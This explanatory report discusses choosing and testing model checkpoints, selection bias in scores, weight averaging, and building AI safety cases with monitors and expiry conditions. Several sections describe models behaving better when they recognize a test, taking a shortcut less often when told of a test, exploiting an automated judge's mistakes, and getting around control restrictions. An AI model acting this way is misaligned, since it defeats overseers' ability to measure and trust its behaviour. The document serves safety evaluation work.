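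Patience works if later minima are only slightly better than the first, as they were in Prechelt's networks, but with delayed generalization the later minimum is far better. In the original division experiment, where the held-out loss started rising around step 100, a patience of 10,000 steps would have stopped the run near step 10,100 and kept the checkpoint from step 100, which could solve almost none of the held-out equations.

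The test error can also fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs with some of the training images mislabeled. In large networks, the test error peaked around the time the network could just fit all its training data, then fell again. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, it could end lower than its first minimum. Medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data did best if training stopped early, and very small ones kept improving throughout. Stopping based on validation performance can therefore give a worse model than continuing to train, as Stephenson and Lee (2021) point out in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*.

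Nakkiran and colleagues think the peak occurs because a network that can barely fit its data has to distort everything else it has learned in order to fit the wrong labels. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* gives another explanation, that different parts of the network learn at different times and each has its own fall and rise in error. Adjusting the step sizes for these parts made early stopping work much better, so a developer may be able to prevent some double descent instead of training past it. Double descent is strongest with wrong labels. With clean labels the peak often flattens into a plateau, but a patience limit will stop training on a plateau too.

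A very long patience limit won't always work, because some networks never generalize, such as those trained on the cubic formula in the original grokking experiments. For small networks, the team can use the delay formulas to set a limit. For larger models, it has to weigh the value of a late gain against the extra training needed to wait for one.

### What more training is worth

Suppose a team could release a tested checkpoint today or train for another month at a cost of $1 million. If the model improves, the gain is worth $10 million, and the team will spend $200,000 on a new full evaluation before release. An improved model has a 10 percent chance of having also picked up a harmful behavior, which would cost $50 million if it reached users. The evaluation has an 80 percent chance of detecting such a behavior.

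| If the model improves | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It has no new harmful behavior | 90 percent | Gain of $10 million |
| It has one, and the evaluation catches it | 8 percent | No gain; the team releases the old checkpoint |
| It has one, and the evaluation misses it | 2 percent | Loss of $40 million |

The average gain is $8.2 million, or $8 million after paying for the evaluation. If the chance of an improvement is 20 percent, the month of training is worth $1.6 million and costs $1 million, so the team should continue. At 5 percent the team should stop, and the break-even chance is 12.5 percent.

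If no test covers the harmful behavior, an improved model is worth only $4.8 million on average. With a 20 percent chance of improvement, the month of training then loses about $40,000. Better tests make longer training more worthwhile, because the team can return to the old checkpoint only if it notices a problem with the new one.

The chance of improvement is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A team can extrapolate gains that come smoothly. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.22 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens of long documents and measured how well it predicted words that depend on distant text. A curve fitted to the first sixth of the run gave a reasonable estimate of the rest, so a team could have judged early on whether the remaining training was worthwhile. However, extrapolating a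 smooth curve can't predict a sudden change.

### Why the best score is too high

The calculation also assumes that the team can recognize a better checkpoint. Suppose it has 20 equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as on the 400-item test described earlier. If the team picks the checkpoint with the highest score, it will pick the one with the largest error in its favor. The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the winning score overstates the model's quality by about 4.7 points. With four checkpoints, the overstatement is still about 2.6 points.

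If the checkpoints really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for dividing it. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, e that of the error in each score, and κ the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution:

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

With s = 1 point and e = 2.5, the top scorer among 20 candidates scores about 5 points above the average candidate. About 4.3 points of that lead are luck and 0.7 are real. If s were also 2.5, the lead would be 6.6 points, and half of it would be real. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which simulates the same problem in randomized experiments, also finds that the bias is largest when candidates are nearly tied and samples are small. In those cases, some statistical corrections make the winner look worse than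 it is.

Giving every checkpoint the same questions reduces the bias, because an error that all the scores share doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.75, the part that differs between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and the overstatement from choosing among 20 falls to 2.3 points. But the chosen checkpoint's score still includes the shared error, which has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

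Testing the selected checkpoint on new questions removes the selection bias, because its luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. Hu and Tang demonstrated this with language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the model's accuracy on held-out questions with a reused set of 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. To measure a gain of a few points, a team would need a few hundred new questions.

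The most direct evidence from actual checkpoints comes from Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They studied 75 short fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points. They split each test in half, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on that half but only 0.05 points better on the other.

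Choosing a checkpoint with a separate validation set did no better. In 60 of the runs, choosing by accuracy on about 310 validation questions gained 0.01 points over the last checkpoint, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation questions, the gain was 0.09 points and the interval again included zero. Choosing by validation loss was worse than keeping the last checkpoint, by 0.7 points in the mathematics runs.

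The last checkpoint is a sensible default for short fine-tuning runs, but a poor one if the model may have declined late in the run, as the digit network did when its accuracy collapsed. Signals that need no labels may not help the team notice a decline, since using them to select checkpoints for Kakati's declining encoders mostly led to checkpoints from after the decline.

### Noise between checkpoints

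Scores also vary because neighboring checkpoints differ slightly. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined the last 30 checkpoints of language models with a billion weights and found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points. A longer test wouldn't remove this variation, because each training step changes a few answers.

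A team can reduce the noise between checkpoints by averaging the scores of several recent ones. When Heineman and colleagues used partly trained models to predict which of two runs would finish ahead, averaging made the predictions more accurate at almost every stage of training. It also helps to use a graded score instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Heineman and colleagues compared the spread of scores among different models with the noise between one model's final checkpoints. On a test of school mathematics, the spread was 1.2 times the noise for accuracy and 7.0 times the noise for a score based on the probability of the right answer.

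Averaged scores are useful for deciding whether a run is still improving, but less useful for choosing which checkpoint to release, because they describe a stretch of the run rather than a single set of weights.

### Averaging the weights

A team can also average the checkpoints themselves. If one weight is 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2 in the last four checkpoints, its average is 1.05. Averaging every weight this way produces a new model that is often better than any of the four. With a high learning rate, the weights keep jumping around a good solution, and averaging cancels many of the jumps.

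Averaging checkpoints has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. In an average of four checkpoints, updates made before the first checkpoint count in full. Updates between the first and second count for three quarters, because only three of the four checkpoints include them. Those in the next interval count for half, and those in the last for a quarter. A falling learning rate also shrinks later updates more than earlier ones. *WSM* (2025) uses this connection to imitate different learning-rate schedules. The imitation is approximate, because a network trained at a lower rate would have passed through different weights and received different updates.

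*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA averaged checkpoints throughout the training of its 120-billion-weight language model. While the learning rate was constant, the best of three averages scored 2 to 4 points higher on 12 benchmarks than the latest checkpoint. Picking the best of three adds a little selection bias to this figure. The advantage almost disappeared as the learning rate fell over the last fifth of the run, but NVIDIA still chose an average as its final base model.

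Other developers report mixed results. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints, and this average consistently beat each of them. In *QAM* (2026), averages beat the latest checkpoint in 45 of 60 comparisons. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), averaging after the learning rate was lowered produced no model that was better across the board, and the developers kept the original checkpoint.

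Averaging also creates more candidates to choose from. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA compared many averages for its larger model, covering different stretches of training and combining the checkpoints in different orders. It chose one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code. The more combinations a developer tries, the more luck is likely to inflate the best score.

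An averaged model needs its own full evaluation, even if the team has tested every checkpoint in the average. The published comparisons mostly measure abilities such as mathematics and code, so they provide little evidence about whether averaging preserves refusals or honesty. If the model's behavior changed between the averaged checkpoints, the average would combine weights from before and after the change and might behave differently from both the earlier and later checkpoints. The team can reduce this risk by averaging only checkpoints saved after the last alarm or other sign of a change.

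### Testing a finished branch

The gain from averaging shows that test results from a checkpoint in the middle of a run can understate what the finished model will do. The learning rate is still high at that point, and the checkpoint usually lacks the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. A low score on a test of dangerous skills may therefore be falsely reassuring.

One remedy is to anneal a copy of the checkpoint, which means lowering its learning rate over a short extra run. The team tests the annealed copy while the main run continues from the original. NVIDIA estimates that on a schedule like its own, about four such branches would have required 4 trillion tokens of training, or 16 percent of the pretraining compute. Averaging checkpoints approximates annealing with much less compute. In 25 comparisons using models with about half a billion weights, Qiao and colleagues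 found that the average of the last four checkpoints from a constant-rate run closely matched a model trained on the same amount of data with a falling rate. NVIDIA's experiments suggest that averaging imitates short annealing periods better than long ones.

Fine-tuning a copy of a checkpoint can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't yet bring out. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested checkpoints of open language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. The weaker checkpoints did no better than chance on some tasks when given a few examples in a prompt. After fine-tuning on a task, checkpoints from earlier in pretraining could beat chance, and with more fine-tuning data, even earlier ones could.

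To make forecasts from this shift, the researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the point at which each group began to beat chance. They extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. On a test of general knowledge, this method predicted when larger models would improve, using checkpoints trained with less than a quarter of the compute needed for that improvement (a factor of 4.3). The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics, but only about 2 for two other tasks.

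A developer could use the same method to forecast a dangerous skill, which would also help it decide whether to continue training. But the method measures progress by pretraining loss, so, like effective compute, it would miss a change that happened while the loss stayed flat. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less about work that combines many skills, such as acting as an agent.

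More recent evidence supports comparing checkpoints through finished branches. Qiao and colleagues took seven checkpoints from their run, trained each to handle still longer texts, and separately gave each the same fine-tuning. Branches from later checkpoints generally did better on long documents and on search and tool-use tasks, although the scores fluctuated. The extra pretraining still made a difference after fine-tuning. These tests measured ability in a fairly small model, and a branch's safety results could differ more from the final model's because they depend heavily on the details of fine-tuning. The team should use a branch for early warning and still test the model it plans to release.

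### Choosing by safety score

Selection bias is most dangerous when the score measures safety. Suppose each of 20 checkpoints gives harmful answers to 5 percent of risky requests, and the developer's limit is 3 percent. On a test with 400 requests, a single checkpoint has a 3.6 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests all 20 on separate sets of requests and releases the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 52 percent. Using the same requests for all of them lowers this chance, but it stays above 3.6 percent.

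Testing a checkpoint on new requests of the same kind would show whether it passed by luck, but not whether it passed because of some quirk of the test. For example, a model might refuse requests in the test's wording but comply with other wording, or behave better when it recognizes a test. Choosing the highest safety score favors such checkpoints as well as those that really are safer. This effect is small if the team chooses once among 20 checkpoints. But if the team picks the best checkpoint, trains from it and picks again with the same test, the process gradually becomes a way of training the model to pass.

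Hu and Tang describe an extreme case in which every proposed change is slightly harmful and the test is too small to measure the harm. A rule that keeps whatever scores higher will still accept some of these changes, so the system gets worse while each accepted change appears to be an improvement. Their experiments came close to this on one task, sorting bank customers' questions. Over repeated rewrites, the score on a 16-question test rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on held-out questions fell by 0.6 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

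For example, *PragReST* (2026) used a fixed procedure to choose a checkpoint of a language model trained to understand implied meaning. It saved a checkpoint at every step, scored them all on the same newly generated questions, excluding any that also appeared in training, and selected the one with the highest score. It did not use the final benchmarks to make this choice. But the selection score relied on the same automated judge as the training reward, so it could favor a checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which only the separate benchmarks could reveal.

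Using a safety test as a fixed pass/fail threshold is safer than using it to rank checkpoints. The team can choose a checkpoint mainly for its usefulness and then require it to pass safety tests that weren't used to choose it. If the team needs safety scores earlier, for example to drop the worst candidates, it should use one set of tests for that and reserve another set, with different kinds of requests, for the final decision.

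### A procedure

1. Freeze a short list of candidates before scoring them. It might contain the last checkpoint, an average of recent ones, and one or two earlier checkpoints that the team has a specific reason to consider. Finish every candidate with the same annealing and fine-tuning, and record a checksum (a short code computed from the file) for each.

2. Choose on one test set, using a rule written down in advance. The team might keep the last checkpoint unless another beats it by at least two points. With four equally good candidates, 1,600 shared questions and a correlation of 0.75 between errors, this rule would lead to an unnecessary switch less than 4 percent of the time.

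3. Confirm the choice on another set. Run the full evaluation on the chosen candidate with questions that had no influence on the choice, and report these results instead of the winning score. If the candidate fails, the team can try the next one, but each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over as many as four attempts, it should use new questions each time and set a limit strict enough that an unsafe model would pass any one attempt at most 1.25 percent of the time.

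4. Release the file that passed, after checking its checksum. If training resumes, or the team averages the checkpoint with others, the result is a new candidate and needs another full evaluation. Once the team has used the confirmation results to decide what to train next, those questions have become part of the selection process, so the next evaluation needs new ones.

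## Stating what the evidence supports in a safety case

After a team chooses and tests a checkpoint, it has to explain to whoever approves the release why the results are good enough. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an AI model, the argument also has to account for when the evidence was collected, because some of it usually comes from weights that the company will not release.

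### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, such as "this model cannot break into a bank's network". Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes a fact. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

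Suppose the model failed all 50 of a team's hacking exercises. That supports the safety claim only if the exercises were easier than a real break-in, the testers got the best performance out of the model, and criminals would not do much better with it. Each of these conditions needs its own support. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize a published template that offers evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two.

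*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds an objective and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, a risk is unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a yearly chance of one in ten million or higher. Tests can't establish such a low rate directly, since it would take about 30 million trials without a failure to show that the chance of failure per trial is below one in ten million. Early safety cases therefore often argue that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm. The scope covers the system and its safeguards, who can use it, how long the case is valid, and which changes require a new one.

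*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build the whole argument. The developer first defines the system and its setting, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. It then divides the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together. The paper sorts arguments for safety into four kinds, and a late change in the model could undermine any of them.

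| Argument | What the developer claims | A late change that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even without restrictions | It gains the missing skill after the test |
| Control | The restrictions prevent the harm | It becomes able to get around them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but behaves well | It starts to respond differently to unfamiliar requests |
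| Deference | A reliable AI adviser judges the model safe | An update makes the adviser less reliable |

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has said that nobody yet knows how to make robust arguments that the most advanced models are safe, so nobody can write a full and correct safety case for one. A team can still use the safety case method for narrower claims, such as how often one version of a model gives harmful advice to customers.

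### Keeping the case up to date

Clymer and colleagues limit each safety case to a "deployment window". For an inability argument, the developer has to show that the model will stay incapable throughout the window, even if it learns or someone modifies it. A trustworthiness argument needs a similar claim about the model's conduct. Extending the window requires a new assessment, and auditors should withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case.

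In Buhl and colleagues' sample case, the developer allows for a year of better prompting and tools, and for extra training equal to about 10 percent of the pretraining compute. Beyond those limits, it has to prepare a new case. These limits suit a skill that grows gradually but work badly for conduct. The models that became misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments did so within about 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code, which is far less than 10 percent of pretraining compute, so the old case would still have covered them.

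In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which developers revise continually with the help of software. As Lee and colleagues describe the proposal, it links claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. For example, a developer that claims its model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests could link that claim to a daily measurement of the refusal rate. If the rate fell below 99 percent, the software could flag the claim and every conclusion that depends on it.

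A dynamic safety case makes it much easier to find conclusions that rest on old results, but its indicators miss whatever the underlying tests miss. A dynamic safety case built on OpenAI's tests in April 2025 would have had no indicator for GPT-4o's flattery.

Lee and colleagues have since written a reusable pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed a formal procedure for changes, that its indicators stayed within preset limits, and that safety tests found "no statistically significant degradation" from the earlier version. The last condition is too weak, because a small test will rarely find a significant difference even when safety has degraded. If an update doubled the rate of harmful answers from 2 to 4 percent, a comparison with 200 requests per version would miss the change about four times in five.

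It is safer to set the largest acceptable increase in the harmful-answer rate in advance and require evidence that the true increase is smaller. Lee and colleagues do this elsewhere, when they compare an AI system with the human process it replaces. With a limit of one percentage point and a harmful-answer rate of 2 percent, a team would need about 2,400 requests per version to have an 80 percent chance of passing an update that left the rate unchanged. The team should also compare each update with the last fully tested version rather than the previous update, because ten updates that each add just under one percentage point could together add almost ten points.

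Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that developers write only when they are ready to deploy. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test planes did not crash. A safety case should likewise start with the design and continue until the system is retired. AI developers understand much less about how their design decisions affect a model's behavior, so their safety cases will have to rely more on tests of the finished model than those in aviation do. But starting early would at least give developers a record of which checkpoint they tested and what they did to it afterward, which is hard to reconstruct later.

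### The claims that timing adds

In the first section's example, a team ran its complete set of tests at step 40,000 and released the checkpoint from step 90,000. To use the old results in a safety case, it would have to support five further claims:

1. **Tested weights.** The results come from the step-40,000 checkpoint, and the released file is the step-90,000 checkpoint. The team identifies both by checksum and records the prompt, tools and safeguards in each test.
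2. **Later training.** The team trained the model for another 50,000 steps, with the same data and settings.
3. **Carry-over.** The old results still apply because the two checkpoints behave alike in the ways that matter.
4. **Blind spots.** The monitor could have missed certain changes, and the team knows roughly how often it misses changes of the kind it was built to detect.
5. **Reopening.** Certain events would end the case or require a review.

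The team could not have supported the third claim, because held-out accuracy rose after step 60,000. Having to write that claim down would have prompted someone to compare the two checkpoints.

The third claim is easier to support for a skill if the new model is weaker overall than one the developer has already assessed. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its conclusions about automated research for the two preceding models relied on a limit "inherited from a more capable prior model". Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so Anthropic did a new assessment. A month later, in its card for Claude Opus 5, which was not more capable overall than Fable 5, Anthropic again relied on an earlier assessment.

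This reasoning is fairly good for broad skills, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one field, and being less capable doesn't make a model better behaved. Anthropic tested conduct separately and found that Opus 5's longer conversations on risky subjects were similar to those of Opus 4.8, an earlier model, but that Opus 5's answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been.

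An assessment can also describe only what has changed since the last one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the alignment section of Anthropic's November card a "delta" for this reason. This avoids repetition, but the conclusion then depends on every earlier assessment in the chain. Each safety case should therefore name the last model that received a full assessment.

### Results from several snapshots

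Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model and bases its final judgment on the release candidates and on trends during training. For Mythos 5, the biology and chemistry results came from two versions. Experts tried to misuse an earlier "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also used this version for trials of how much the model helped people plan attacks and for automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final model for automated tests on new biological weapons and for an exercise with six biologists. Anthropic did not compare the two versions directly, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be "broadly similar".

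This gap matters little for known weapons. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with them and protects it accordingly, so a somewhat stronger final version would not have changed the decision.

The gap between versions matters more for new weapons, because the case was close enough that a modest difference could change the answer. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. The two trials with people were small (five teams of three in one, ten chemists in the other) and used the earlier version. Anthropic also had automated results from the final model, and it added safeguards to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology.

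Comparing the two versions directly would have strengthened the argument. Refusals did not lower the final model's scores on the automated tests for new weapons, so Anthropic could have given the same tests to the earlier version. Similar scores would not have proved that the two versions were equally useful to a team of experts, but a large difference would have been a good reason to repeat the trials.

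Outside testers also received different versions of the model, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some not. A safety case should therefore state which version each outside result came from.

The weights alone don't identify what the developer tested. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters and passes some requests to an older model. By June 11, Anthropic had changed how one of these safeguards worked and revised the card to match. A checksum of the weights would not have revealed that change.

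### Why test early versions

Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before it published the system card. A 24-hour review beforehand was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The early version was the right one to test for that purpose, because it was the one staff would use.

Early tests also help a company prepare for the public release. A trial with outside experts can take weeks to organize, run and grade, so a company that starts one only when the weights are final has to delay the release or go ahead without the results. Problems found during training are also easier to fix, and testing a version that hasn't been trained to refuse can reveal skills that the final model's refusals would hide.

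The objection to relying on these results is that they come from different weights and, like most tests in the middle of a run, tend to understate what the final model can do. A company that has already paid for an expensive trial also has an incentive to believe that the tested and final versions are similar.

The company can reduce this problem by treating reassuring and worrying results differently. If an early version has a dangerous skill, the company should assume that the final model has it too, unless new tests show otherwise. If that assumption is wrong, the worst result is some unnecessary safeguards. If the early version lacks the skill, the company should rely on that result only after comparing the two versions directly. The company should retest conduct, such as honesty or refusals, on the final model whatever the early results were, because the last stages of training are often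 intended to change it.

### What no alarm is worth

A team may also argue that an early result still applies because its monitor raised no alarm after the test. The value of this evidence depends on how often the monitor misses changes.

On Kakati's image encoders, the best ordinary monitors caught 9 of 26 declines on time, and one of them raised false alarms in 2 of 13 other runs. If a team thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a late change, it would expect 100 of 1,000 such runs to change and 900 not to. A monitor with those rates would raise no alarm in about 65 of the runs that changed and 762 of those that did not. The chance of a change after no alarm is therefore 65 / (65 + 762), or about 8 percent, which is only slightly below the team's original estimate.

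The unusual monitor that used knowledge of how the images were made did far better. It caught 24 of 26 declines and raised 1 false alarm in 13 runs. At those rates, it would raise no alarm in only about 8 of the 100 runs that changed and in 831 of the others, so when there is no alarm, the chance of a change falls to about 1 percent.

| Chance of a change before monitoring | After no alarm, 9 of 26 caught | After no alarm, 24 of 26 caught |
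|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.08 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 44 percent | 8 percent |

These rates come from small image encoders and only illustrate the calculation. Nobody knows the corresponding rates for a large language model. The calculation also assumes that every run with a decline but no timely alarm had no alarm at all. Some of those runs may have had an alarm at the wrong time, in which case a run with no alarm would be slightly stronger evidence against a decline than calculated.

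Even for these encoders, the rates are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for 24 catches in 26 runs goes down to about 75 percent. If the true catch rate were that low, the absence of an alarm would lower a 10 percent chance to 3 percent instead of 1 percent.

A team can easily overstate its evidence by counting each quiet checkpoint separately. If each of ten quiet checkpoints were independent evidence as strong as a whole quiet run with the weaker monitor, together they would lower the chance from 10 percent to 0.8 percent. But a monitor that can't detect a change at one checkpoint will probably miss it at the next nine. The detection rate applies to the whole run, so the team can use it only once. A second monitor that reads similar signals and misses the same changes adds much less than its own detection rate suggests.

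The same formula gives the detection rate a team needs. A monitor that raises false alarms in a tenth of unchanged runs has to catch about 92 percent of changes to lower a 10 percent chance of a change to 1 percent. To show that it does with 95 percent confidence, the team would need about 35 practice runs with a change, and the monitor would have to catch every one.

Testing the final weights directly is usually easier. If a full evaluation catches 80 percent of harmful changes and has a 5 percent false alarm rate, finding nothing would lower the chance of a harmful change from 10 percent to 2.3 percent. A monitor that has raised no alarm is therefore most useful for evidence the team can't easily collect again, such as a long trial with experts.

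### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. If this ability grows during training, test scores can change even if the model's behavior with real users stays the same.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of risky requests in normal use but to none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 32 percent of the test requests, the measured rate is 6.8 percent. If a later checkpoint recognizes 43 percent, the measured rate falls to 5.7 percent, and the model appears safer even though its rate in normal use hasn't changed. If that checkpoint's rate in normal use had instead risen to almost 12 percent, the measured rate would have stayed at 6.8 percent, and monitoring based only on the measured rate would have missed the increase.

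*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audits gave high awareness scores to 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. A high score means that the model's internal activity suggested it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. Awareness could make that choice better or worse, so these figures don't show that Mythos 5.2 hides bad behavior 43 percent of the time. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

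A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Anthropic released the Fable version of the same model on November 9 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, peralice reported giving it a task with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Some prompts began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a test of behavior.

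| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57 percent | 53 percent |
| Fable 5.2 | 34 percent | 7 percent |

The newer model took the shortcut 87 percent less often than the older one when a line announced the test, but only 40 percent less often without that line. A team that used only obvious tests would have greatly overestimated the improvement. peralice calls the findings tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The model may also have suspected a test without the announcement, so the 34 percent rate measured that way may not be how often it takes the shortcut in real use.

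A team can track this effect by giving each checkpoint matched requests, with and without clear signs of a test. If the gap between the two grows, the old baseline no longer measures the same thing, and the team should set a new one before comparing safety scores. Removing obvious signs won't remove every clue, so the team should also look at real use. Buhl and colleagues recommend tracking how well a safeguard works after release, which gives the team a rate to compare with its test result. In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, a method that doesn't depend on finding every clue in the prompt.

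### A sample claim and its expiry conditions

Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-support assistant for 10,000 steps and wants to release the last checkpoint. Its safety case might contain the following statement, with invented figures:

> Until June 30, version 7 of the assistant, with its current prompt and filter, will give harmful advice in fewer than 1 percent of ordinary customer conversations in English. We tested the exact file we are releasing on 600 new requests, half of which looked like a test and half like customers' messages, and found no harmful answers. Our experts tested the checkpoint from step 8,000 for dangerous skills, and we then trained for 2,000 more steps with the same data and settings. Both checkpoints answered the same 1,600 questions about those skills, and the later one scored 0.4 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from −1.1 to +1.9. We had decided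 to repeat the experts' tests if the upper end of that interval exceeded 3 points. Our monitor raised no alarm between the two checkpoints. It has caught 18 of 20 changes and raised a false alarm in 1 of 20 unchanged runs. It does not cover other languages or conversations of more than 20 messages.

With no harmful advice in 600 answers, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of harmful advice is 0.5 percent. The company claims only a limit of 1 percent, to leave room for differences between its test requests and real conversations. The monitor provides supporting evidence that the model didn't change late in training. If the chance of a late change was 10 percent before monitoring, the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1.2 percent, or 3.6 percent if the true detection rate is at the low end of its 95 percent interval. The company doesn't use the monitor to support the claim about harmful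 advice, because it tested for harmful advice on the final weights.

The company should also decide in advance what would end the claim or require a review.

| Event | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Anyone changes the weights, even by averaging checkpoints | Treats the result as a new version and tests it before release |
| The company changes the prompt, filter, tools or group of users | Repeats the affected tests before making the change |
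| Reviewers find harmful advice in more than 1 percent of a sample of real conversations | Returns users to the previous version and reopens the case |
| The two kinds of test request start to give clearly different results | Stops relying on the harmful-advice result until it has a better test |
| A new jailbreak appears, or a related model causes a serious incident | Reviews the case within a week |
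| June 30 arrives | Renews the claim with new tests or withdraws the model |

A serious incident belongs in the table because new evidence can weaken a safety case even if the model hasn't changed. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

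The end date covers slower changes that no single event would reveal, such as customers asking about new subjects. The end date applies to the previous version too, so if the company plans to return users to that version in an emergency, it has to keep that version's safety case up to date.
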